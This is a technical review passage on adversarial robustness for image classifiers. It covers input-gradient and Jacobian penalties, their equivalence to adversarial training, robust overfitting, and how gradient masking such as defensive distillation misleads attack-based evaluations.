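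Their encoder used the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is h(1 − h), where h is the output. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 at an output of 0.99, so the same incoming weights can give very different derivatives. The penalty can therefore fall without the weights shrinking if the units' outputs move towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. On MNIST, 86% of the contractive encoder's units were in these flat regions for a typical image, compared with 13% for an encoder trained with weight decay.

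Rifai and colleagues also compared the two penalties, setting each to the strength that gave the best classifier. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered the average size of the encoder's Jacobian by 22%, and the contractive penalty lowered it by 95%. Classifiers initialised from the encoders had a test error of 55.5% with no penalty, 55.0% with weight decay and 47.9% with the contractive penalty. These results are poor by later standards, but they show that a derivative penalty can improve ordinary accuracy more than weight decay does. Gu and Rigazio later used the idea in their contractive networks to defend against adversarial examples.

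### Where the two aims part

A method that resists small changes on average may still fail against the worst one. In the linear example with 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker can move the score 100 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does. To match an attacker with a budget of 0.03, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3, which would obscure the image.

Bishop showed that training with noise is a form of gradient penalty, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that noise gave almost no protection against adversarial examples, probably because the penalty was too weak. The variance of the noise sets the strength of the penalty, and noise mild enough to leave the image readable gives a weak one. A defender who penalises the derivatives directly can choose a much larger coefficient without altering the image.

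The choice of norm matters too. Weight decay, Bishop's penalty and the contractive penalty all sum squares, which suits noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the right penalty for an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. For instance, the squared weights sum to 1 both in the linear example and in a model with one weight of 1 and 9,999 weights of zero, so weight decay is the same for both and random noise has the same typical effect. But an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 moves the score by 3 in the linear example and by only 0.03 in the second model. A squared penalty is a better match for an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, who can move both scores equally far.

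Someone who wants ordinary accuracy increases the penalty only while accuracy on unaltered validation images improves. A defender also measures robust accuracy, and may keep increasing the penalty even if clean accuracy falls somewhat. The two may therefore use the same formula with very different coefficients. They may also want flatness over different distances. Rifai and colleagues found that their encoder flattened the space near images more strongly than the space further away. They wanted this, because equal flattening at every distance would only rescale the features. For a defender, this is a drawback if the flattening fades within the perturbation budget.

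Theory connects robustness with generalisation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. Some of these bounds grow in proportion to the largest Lipschitz constant among the models that training could select. Lowering that constant can therefore reduce the risk of overfitting as well as limit the effect of a perturbation. However, a model with a small gap can still have a large error. For example, a model that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero and can be equally bad on training images and new ones. Good accuracy also doesn't require a small Lipschitz bound, since AlexNet succeeded despite the large bounds on its layers.

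### Gradient penalties and clean accuracy

Varga and colleagues tested whether gradient penalties still improve ordinary accuracy in modern networks. They used double backpropagation, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a penalty they called SpectReg, which penalises the gradient of a random combination of the scores. On average, the SpectReg penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian.

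Both helped most when training data were scarce. With 2,000 MNIST images, a network with neither weight decay nor a gradient penalty reached 97.25% accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Weight decay alone raised this to 97.40%, and double backpropagation alone raised it to 97.95%. Using both gave 97.92%, so weight decay added nothing to the gradient penalty. Double backpropagation also combined well with dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random units during training. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 57.5% with double backpropagation and to 59.2% with SpectReg.

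The benefit was much smaller with the full CIFAR-10 training set and data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the images). Double backpropagation raised accuracy from 93.71% to 94.14% at the best strength, and SpectReg made almost no difference. Varga and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the single best figure is weak evidence. Double backpropagation also beat the baseline at six of the seven strengths they tried, which is more persuasive, though it fell slightly below the baseline at the strongest.

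Varga and colleagues also addressed the objection that a network could satisfy the penalty by being flat at the training points and steep between them. They trained a small network on 100 noisy samples of a sine curve. A moderate penalty made the learned function smoother everywhere and cut its error on new points to about a tenth. To check that the network could represent the bad solution, they added a copy of every training point, shifted by 0.001 but with the same target value. The network fitted these flat steps, so they concluded that such solutions exist but gradient descent does not find them when training with the penalty. The experiment is good evidence for ordinary accuracy but much weaker evidence for robustness. The curve has only one input, whereas an image has thousands of directions in which the function could be steep, and they did not run an attack to look for one.

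### Ordinary regularisers in adversarial training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, asked the opposite question of whether regularisers designed for clean accuracy also improve robustness. They had found that adversarial training is unusually prone to overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a large network's test error under PGD fell to 43.2% soon after they first reduced the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the network kept improving on perturbed training images. Over the same period, its error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

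Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and tried several common remedies while adversarially training a smaller network. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out images, here measured under attack, is lowest. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. They also tried adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

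| Remedy | Final clean error | Final robust error | Lowest robust error during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 18.2% | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 15.9% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Weight decay | 15.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 16.8% | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 23.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra images | 23.0% | 47.1% | 40.2% |

The two weight penalties produced the lowest clean errors and the highest final robust errors. Rice and colleagues give the robust error for weight decay as 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in an appendix, but both figures are higher than the error with early stopping. Stronger weight penalties removed the gap between training and test error, but only by raising both. The same can happen with the generalisation bounds, because they limit the gap and not the error itself.

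Early stopping is an old regulariser, so the experiment does not show that ordinary methods are useless against attacks. Early stopping worked here because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by robust error. Combining it with weight penalties, cutout or mixup improved the result by at most 0.4 percentage points. None of the remedies penalised the input gradient, so the experiment did not test whether such a penalty would reduce robust overfitting.

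Extra data helped much more. With the additional images, the final robust error fluctuated widely between passes through the data, but the best model reached 40.2%. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting disappeared when training included 500,000 extra images labelled in this way. That paper also argues that augmentation can improve robustness, so the weak results for cutout and mixup may not apply to other forms of augmentation.

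Robust overfitting also affects the comparison between TRADES and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, because most of the new penalty's apparent advantage came from early stopping. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES had a robust error of 43.4% with early stopping and 50.6% when trained to the end. With early stopping, the older method reached 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same attack.

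## Penalising the input gradient: derivation, algorithm and variants

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch. A gradient penalty replaces that attack with a formula that treats the loss as linear near each image.

### From the worst loss to a penalty

Let g be the input gradient at an image x. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ.

The attacker cannot change L(x), so the task is to make g · δ as large as possible with a δ no larger than ε. By the definition of a dual norm, the largest value is ε times the dual norm of g. The defender therefore minimises

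E [ L(x) + ε‖g‖∗ ],

where ‖·‖∗ is the norm dual to the attacker's.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this objective for all the ℓp norms, a family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They also found the perturbation that reaches the maximum. It changes pixel i by

ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖∗)^(1/(p − 1)).

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (3, −4) and the budget is 0.1. The attacker's best perturbation depends on the norm that limits it:

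| Attacker's norm | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | (0.1, −0.1) | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08) | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | (0, −0.1) | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ attacker changes both pixels by the full budget, as in the fast gradient sign method. The ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest derivative. A defender who expects ℓ∞ attacks should therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

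Lyu and colleagues preferred the ℓ2 penalty. They considered the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions of the gradient equally, and they disliked the ℓ∞ penalty because it acts on only one pixel's derivative. These are reasons of mathematical taste, and they matter little if the expected attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. During training, they perturbed each image with the formula above and minimised the loss on the result, which roughly doubled the training time. They did not compute the penalty itself, so their "gradient regularization" was adversarial training with a one-step attack.

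### Why many penalties square the norm

Most gradient penalties use the squared norm, which does not follow from a fixed budget. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived it by changing the attacker's problem. They objected that a fixed budget ignores a perturbation that is only slightly too large. In their version the attacker may use a perturbation v of any size, but pays a cost that grows with its square:

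max over v of L(x + v) − ‖v‖² / (2c).

A larger constant c reduces the penalty on large perturbations. To first order, a perturbation of size r raises the loss by at most r‖g‖∗ and incurs a penalty of r²/(2c). The difference is greatest when r = c‖g‖∗, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖∗². For example, if the gradient's norm is 5 and c is 0.02, the attacker chooses a perturbation of size 0.1. It raises the loss by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25.

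An attacker can raise the loss more with a perturbation of a given size on images where the loss is steep, so those images matter more for the defence. An image with ten times the gradient norm of another adds ten times as much to a penalty on the norm and 100 times as much to a penalty on the squared norm.

Finlay and Oberman's Proposition 3.1 also allows for curvature. If the loss bends upwards by at most C, the extra rise is at most Cr²/2, and the same calculation gives the upper bound

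E [ L(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖∗² ], with λ = c / (1 − cC),

as long as cC is less than 1. The proof requires a model and loss that are twice differentiable, which ReLU networks are not, and C is unknown for any large network. In practice the engineer chooses λ by experiment. The proposition therefore justifies the form of the penalty but does not guarantee the robustness of a model trained with it.

The printed derivation contains two errors. The curvature term is missing a factor of ½. For a fixed budget, the text also multiplies the gradient's norm by one over the budget when it should multiply it by the budget itself, so following the printed version would weaken the penalty as the attacker became stronger.

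### The link with adversarial training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that gradient penalties and adversarial training coincide for small budgets. They considered the form of adversarial training that averages the loss on the clean image and on its perturbed copy. To first order the perturbed loss is L(x) + ε‖g‖∗, so the average is

L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖∗.

Training with FGSM is then the same as penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and training with an ℓ2 attack is the same as double backpropagation, except that double backpropagation usually squares the norm. Mądry and colleagues train on perturbed images alone, so by the same expansion the weight on their penalty would be ε rather than ε/2. This equivalence between adversarial training and a gradient penalty is the counterpart of Bishop's result for random noise.

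*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) also interprets one-step adversarial training as a penalty on the average gradient norm. It proposes adding the largest gradient norm in each batch as a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but acknowledges that the largest gradient at the training images can grossly underestimate the true constant.

To test the equivalence, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD. Networks trained at matching strengths had nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. The attacks changed pixels by at most 0.5% of their range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The experiment therefore supports the equivalence for small budgets but does not test it for larger ones.

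The choice between ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties made almost no difference once the strengths were rescaled. In the trained networks, the two norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional, although in general two gradients with the same ℓ2 norm can have very different ℓ1 norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the derivatives for different pixels behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size, so the gradient is not concentrated on a few pixels and shrinking one norm shrinks the other.

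### Larger images

Vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs, n, which affects how strong a penalty has to be. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in a ReLU network at the start of training, the ℓ2 norm of each score's gradient does not depend on n. If the gradient is spread evenly over n pixels, its ℓ1 norm is therefore proportional to √n.

The proof does not cover residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Starting with smaller weights would reduce the gradients, but in a deep network the signal would fade before it reached the output.

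To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training strong enough to stop vulnerability from growing with image size also began to reduce accuracy.

Because vulnerability grows with √n, a penalty strength chosen for small images may be too weak for large ones. The gradient's ℓ1 norm grows with image size but its ℓ2 norm does not, so the coefficient of an unsquared ℓ2 penalty has to grow in proportion to √n if the attacker may still change each pixel by the same amount.

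Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A gradient penalty acts directly only on the training images, so a low penalty at the end of training is weak evidence that gradients are small on other images.

### One training step of double backpropagation

Reducing the penalty during training requires computing how the input gradient changes with the weights, which is a derivative of a derivative. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), earlier researchers found this difficult to compute for deep networks and used approximations. The paper gives an exact algorithm for a wide range of gradient penalties. Modern software can differentiate through its own derivative calculations, so the penalty now takes only a few lines of code.

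A model with one input x and one weight w is enough to show the steps. Its output is wx, the target is t, and the loss is ½(wx − t)². The penalty is (λ/2)g², where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Let w = 2, x = 1, t = 1 and λ = 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.1.

1. The forward pass computes the output, 2, and the loss, 0.5.
2. The first backward pass computes the input gradient, g = (wx − t)w = 2. The weight gradient of the ordinary loss is (wx − t)x = 1.
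3. The penalty is 0.05 × 2² = 0.2.
4. The second backward pass differentiates the penalty with respect to the weight. The input gradient changes at a rate of 2wx − t = 3 as w changes, so the penalty changes at a rate of λ × 2 × 3 = 0.6.
5. The update subtracts the learning rate times both weight derivatives: w = 2 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.6) = 1.84. Without the penalty, the new weight would be 1.9.

In a deep network, the fourth step goes back through the calculation of the input gradient and then through the original forward pass. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, whose second half is the first backward pass. If applying one layer's weights counts as one operation, an ordinary training step on L layers takes 2L − 1 operations and double backpropagation takes 4L − 1. For 20 layers, double backpropagation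 takes 79 operations instead of 39, or about twice the work.

This method can work on ReLU networks because training differentiates the input gradient with respect to the weights, and Etmann shows that this derivative is generally not zero. The second derivative of each score with respect to the input is zero within a linear piece, where the gradient is constant, but training does not need it. A small change in the weights can still make the gradient jump if it moves an image from one piece to another, though Etmann argues that averaging over a batch makes these jumps less of a problem.

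### Measuring the slope with a small step

Finlay and Oberman avoid the derivative of a derivative by measuring the slope with a short step. They compute the input gradient, divide it by its ℓ2 norm to get a direction d, and move the image a distance h in that direction. The squared norm is then approximately

( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )².

Training treats d as a constant and differentiates the two losses with respect to the weights. Holding d constant introduces no first-order error because d is already the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a slight turn barely changes the slope. Danskin's theorem holds for the same reason.

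In the one-weight example, d is 1 because the loss rises as x increases. With h = 0.01, the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.5202, so the estimated slope is 0.0202/0.01 = 2.02, compared with a true value of 2. The estimated derivative of the penalty with respect to the weight is 0.61 instead of 0.6.

Finlay and Oberman report that this was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The two methods need nearly the same number of layer operations, so the speedup probably comes from how software stores and processes second derivatives.

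For ℓ∞ attacks, the method replaces d with the signs of the gradient, divided by √n. The formula then gives the squared ℓ1 norm divided by n, where n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dividing by n does not affect training once λ is tuned, but a value of λ from an exact ℓ1 penalty cannot be reused.

The estimate also includes some curvature, because it averages the slope over the step. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage, since a model trained this way has to be flat near the image as well as at it. But the step is very short. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 step of 0.01 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about a twentieth of one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

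### Differentiating the loss or the scores

In the one-weight example, training ends at w = 1, where the output equals the target. The input gradient of the loss is then zero, and so is the penalty, but the output still changes by 1 for each unit of change in the input. A penalty on the slope of the output would lower the weight further. The effect of a defence therefore depends greatly on which quantity's gradient it penalises.

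Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. They also tried replacing the correct label with equal probabilities for all classes, which amounts to penalising the gradient of the average log probability. The table compares these penalties for a two-class classifier whose margin changes by 1 per unit of input. Each entry is the size of the derivative for a given probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

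| Quantity differentiated | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Average log probability | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss gradient nearly vanishes when the model is confident and correct. Lyu and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the penalty then does not regularise more than necessary. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, considered it a weakness, because the penalty has little effect on examples that the model already classifies well.

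For robustness, Seck and colleagues have the better argument. Suppose a model of this kind has a margin of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and the margin can fall by 10 per unit of perturbation. The loss is 0.01 and its gradient is only 0.1, so the first-order formula predicts a loss of 0.06 for a budget of 0.5. But the margin falls to −0.4, so the answer is wrong and the loss is 0.91. A penalty on the margin's slope would have been based on the slope of 10 rather than the loss gradient of 0.1.

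The tests do not establish which version is more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez kept the loss version because it was the more robust in their experiments. In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) penalised the gradient of the margin instead and found this more robust than the loss version against nearly all their attacks.

The margin penalty needs only one gradient per image, but it uses only the wrong class with the highest score, which is not always the easiest to reach. If that class is 2 points behind the correct class and gains 1 point on it per unit of perturbation, the attacker needs a perturbation of 2. If another wrong class is 3 points behind but gains 10 points per unit, a perturbation of 0.3 is enough, yet the penalty does not include that class.

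### Penalising the whole Jacobian

A defender can include every class by penalising the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the input. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so a defender can apply it to an existing network.

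Their justification starts from the DeepFool estimate of the distance to the boundary between two classes, which is the difference between the scores divided by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between their gradients. That norm is never more than √2 times the Frobenius norm. To first order, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer is therefore at least

margin / (√2 · ‖J‖),

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. A margin of 3 and a norm of 1 give a distance of at least 2.1. The cross-entropy loss increases the numerator and the penalty decreases the denominator, so training needs both. The bound depends on the Jacobian at the image itself, so it is not a guarantee.

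On MNIST, the penalty cut the average norm at the clean images from 0.14 to 0.03. With the penalty, the average norm at images perturbed by DeepFool was 0.055, about 75% higher than at the clean images. The penalty also flattened the region around the clean images, but less than at the images themselves.

The Frobenius norm penalty also counts changes that raise every class score equally, even though these cannot affect the predicted class. The cross-Lipschitz penalty avoids this by using the differences between the classes' gradients.

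The penalty's norm should again match the attack. The Frobenius norm suits ℓ2 attacks, and Seck and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries for ℓ∞ attacks. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that the ordinary loss plus the matching Jacobian penalty is an approximate upper bound on the worst-case loss. The penalty's coefficient grows with the attack budget and the Lipschitz constants, but the paper adds an adjustable factor because the bound may be loose.

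Seck and colleagues also applied their penalty at a second point, an FGSM copy of each image. They reasoned that if the outputs are flat at two nearby points, they should be almost constant on the line between them. This is plausible for a short line, but the outputs could still change sharply partway along it. When they combined the penalty with adversarial training, they saved time by summing the classes' derivatives for each pixel before taking the absolute value. Derivatives with opposite signs cancel, so the sum can be zero even when every output is sensitive to that pixel.

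### Estimating the Jacobian with random vectors

The exact Frobenius norm requires a separate gradient for each class, so the computation Etmann counts for the penalty grows in proportion to the number of classes. A shortcut for ReLU networks saves only about a third of that computation. The method is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the squared Frobenius norm from a single gradient. For each image, they choose a random unit vector with one entry per class, weight the class scores by its entries, and compute the input gradient of the weighted sum. The squared ℓ2 norm of this gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals the squared Frobenius norm on average.

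Suppose two classes have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the squared Frobenius norm is 10. A random vector along the first class's axis gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and one along the second's gives 2 × 1 = 2. Other directions give estimates in between, and the average over all directions is 10. A single estimate is poor, but the errors tend to cancel across a batch. With batches of 100 images, Hoffman and colleagues found that one random vector per image trained almost the same model as the exact penalty. A training step took about 1.3 times as long as usual on a small MNIST network and at most about twice as long on the other networks.

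Their displayed formula for the estimate leaves out the number of classes, although the derivation and algorithm include it. Copying the formula would make the penalty ten times too weak on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet. Varga and colleagues had already found that, for clean accuracy, a random projection did no worse than the full Jacobian, and penalising the scores worked slightly better than penalising the probabilities.

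The method is still in use. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives versions that put the random vector on either the output side or the input side. The input version picks a random direction in image space and measures how fast the scores change along it, which uses a forward pass instead of a backward pass.

### Penalising each layer

The earliest of these defences applied the penalty one layer at a time. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first tried to clean adversarial images with an autoencoder before classifying them. The autoencoder removed at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, the attack needed less distortion than an attack on the classifier alone (0.049 instead of 0.084 on one MNIST network). They concluded that robustness had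 to come from training the whole classifier.

Gu and Rigazio wrote that the deep contractive network would ideally penalise the Jacobian of its output with respect to its input. They considered this too computationally demanding, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian with respect to the layer before it. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so it is small if each of them is small.

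The layerwise penalty can be large even when the whole network's gradient is small, because one layer can undo the amplification of another. In the two-weight example of the previous section, the weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) give the same function, but the layers' slopes add up to 10.1 and 2, so the penalty is about five times larger for the first pair. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their layerwise penalty limits what the network can learn and does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem.

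Gu and Rigazio tested four MNIST networks, and the attack fooled the contractive versions on 100% of the images. The rate was this high by design, because the attack had no fixed distortion budget and they tuned it on each network until the network misclassified at least 99% of the perturbed images. Such an attack can succeed against any useful classifier, so the meaningful result is how much distortion it needed.

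| Network | Distortion, original | Distortion, contractive | Increase | Clean error, original | Clean error, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.107 | 27% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.102 | 17% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.106 | 8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.106 | 12% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Silva and Najafirad describe the necessary noise as considerably higher, but the increases were only 8% to 27%. Adding random noise during training had much of the same effect. On the network with two layers of 200 units, noise in the input and hidden layers raised the distortion to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty.

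A better attack might also have needed less distortion. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that the evidence for deep contractive networks came from attacks based on L-BFGS, the optimisation method Szegedy and colleagues used, and that researchers have since introduced many stronger attacks.

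## When a small gradient does not mean a robust model: masking and curvature

A gradient penalty controls the slope at the training images, but an attacker can move away from them. Suppose a model has a single input x and its margin is

tanh(50(0.1 − x)).

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat except near zero. If a classifier's margin is tanh(50(0.1 − x)), then at x = 0 the margin is 0.9999 and its slope is about −0.009. Dividing the margin by the size of the slope gives a first-order estimate that the decision boundary is about 110 away, but the label flips at x = 0.1. The margin is still 0.987 at x = 0.05, and nearly all of the fall comes between there and the boundary, where the slope reaches −50.

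### Three conditions for a stable prediction

Finlay and Oberman worked out what else has to hold before a small gradient implies robustness. They measure the loss ℓ as the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so the model is right as long as ℓ is below ℓ₀ = 0. Their Proposition 2.2 gives two lower bounds on the perturbation v that an attacker needs. One uses L, the Lipschitz constant of the loss:

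‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L.

The other uses the gradient at the image together with ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, at any input, for perturbations up to size ε. The attacker needs a perturbation of at least ε if

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ ≥ ε.

In the tanh example, the Lipschitz bound is 0.9999/50, or 0.02, and the bound with ω is about 0.037. Both are safe underestimates of the true distance, 0.1. The second is still too low because ω covers every input, including those close to the boundary, where the linear approximation is worst.

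According to the proposition, a model is robust if the gap between the current loss and the loss at misclassification is large, the gradient is small, and the error of the linear approximation is small. The estimate of 110 used the gap and the gradient but ignored the error.

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty reduced the error as well as the gradient. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the estimated error ω was 1.80 for an undefended network and 0.02 for one trained with the stronger of their two penalties. If the outputs are probabilities, as in their derivation, the gap cannot exceed 1, so an error of 1.80 makes the bound useless for the undefended network.

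Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so these values of ω are estimates from sampling, which can miss the worst case. For one penalised network, the estimated bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but attacks raised the error rate to 58.7%. A bound that uses an estimated ω gives a rough indication of robustness but does not certify it.

### Defensive distillation and saturated outputs

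Measuring an ordinary linear classifier's margin in probabilities gives the tanh curve. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities is the tanh of half the difference between the scores. If the scores differ by 10 − 100x, the probabilities differ by tanh(50(0.1 − x)). An attacker who uses the scores can divide the initial difference, 10, by the rate at which it shrinks, 100, and find the boundary at exactly 0.1.

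Multiplying or dividing the scores by a constant leaves the boundary where it is, but it changes everything else that an attacker or a tester might measure in the probabilities:

| Scores | Margin at x = 0 | Slope at x = 0 | Steepest slope | First-order distance | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unchanged | 0.9999 | 0.009 | 50 | 110 | 0.02 |
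| Multiplied by 100 | 1 | about 10⁻⁴³⁰ | 5,000 | about 10⁴³⁰ | 0.0002 |

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which produces the bottom row. It trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network assigned to each class, and it can make the network's scores 100 times larger. When the network is in use, these large scores push one probability to almost exactly 1 and the rest to almost exactly 0, so a small change in the input barely moves them.

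Saturation defeats a gradient attack by making the gradient so small that it rounds to zero. FGSM needs only the sign of the gradient, so it can use a slope of −0.009. But standard number formats cannot represent 10⁻⁴³⁰ and store it as zero, which has no sign, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Silva and Najafirad recount that distillation weakened FGSM and the L-BFGS attack, and that Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks in response. The new attacks used the scores, which do not saturate, instead of the probabilities.

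Finlay and Oberman use distillation to illustrate their proposition. Dividing the scores by a large constant (a high "temperature") shrinks the gap towards zero, and multiplying them by one makes the Lipschitz constant grow towards infinity. The table shows that the lower bound approaches zero only when the scores are multiplied, although Finlay and Oberman write that it does so in both cases. When the scores are divided, the gap and the slope shrink together and the bound settles at the true distance. Their broader point is correct, since neither change makes the model harder to fool.

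### Which condition each kind of masking breaks

Shrinking all the outputs makes the gradient small, but it violates the condition on the gap because it also shrinks the gap an attacker has to close. Saturated outputs satisfy the conditions on the gap and on the gradient at the image, but violate the one on the linear approximation. So does a preprocessing step that rounds pixel values, which makes the loss a step function, flat except for sudden jumps.

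If a model's random layers add fresh noise each time it runs, the gradient from any single run is unreliable, although the average loss may be as steep as before. The condition on the gradient then fails, and an attacker can recover the slope by averaging the gradient over many runs. Silva and Najafirad describe one such defence, which inserts noise layers into the network, as gradient masking.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined recent defences and found that many relied on some form of masking. Attacks designed to bypass the masking sharply reduced their robust accuracy, while adversarial training remained effective. Several of the broken defences were based on the idea that gradients should be small, and Finlay and Oberman report that researchers have since treated such defences with "a healthy dose of skepticism".

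### Flat at the image or flat across the budget

Silva and Najafirad remark that a very smooth loss keeps attackers from finding a useful direction. That could describe either a successfully regularised model or a masked one. The two differ in how far the flat region extends compared with the perturbation budget.

At x = 0, the tanh model is robust with a budget of 0.05, because its margin never falls below 0.987. The same model is vulnerable with a budget of 0.2, but we cannot detect this from its gradient at x = 0, which does not depend on the budget.

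The remark also does not cover models whose loss is rough. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 image for networks trained against weak attacks. The surface was jagged, so the gradient at the image did not point in a direction useful to an attacker. Gradient attacks with few steps failed on these networks because of this roughness, which is the opposite of the reason the survey gives.

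### How to check for masking

The most direct check for gradient masking is an attack that does not use gradients. If it succeeds on images where PGD fails, there are adversarial examples that the gradients did not lead PGD to. In the tanh model with a budget of 0.2, even random guessing works, because a quarter of the allowed inputs lie beyond 0.1. Images have far too many dimensions for guessing, so researchers use methods such as SPSA, which estimates the slope by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly chosen points. Because the points are some distance apart, the estimate can detect a sharp change in the loss that the gradient at the image does not reflect.

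Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images per dataset with four methods, including the gradient-free Boundary attack, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. That perturbation came from PGD for most images but from one of the other attacks for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated their networks' robustness.

Transferred examples are another way to check for masking. The three versions of the linear classifier in the table share the same adversarial examples, so an attacker can make them using the version with divided scores, whose gradient is informative, and use them against the saturated version. If examples made on a substitute network fool a model more often than direct white-box attacks do, the white-box attacks are failing because they lack a good gradient.

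A tester can also increase the perturbation budget. With a large enough budget, robust accuracy must fall to the level of guessing or below, so if it levels off well above that, the attack has stopped working. Adding steps and random restarts tests the attack at a fixed budget. If robust accuracy then drops a lot, the earlier attack had not converged.

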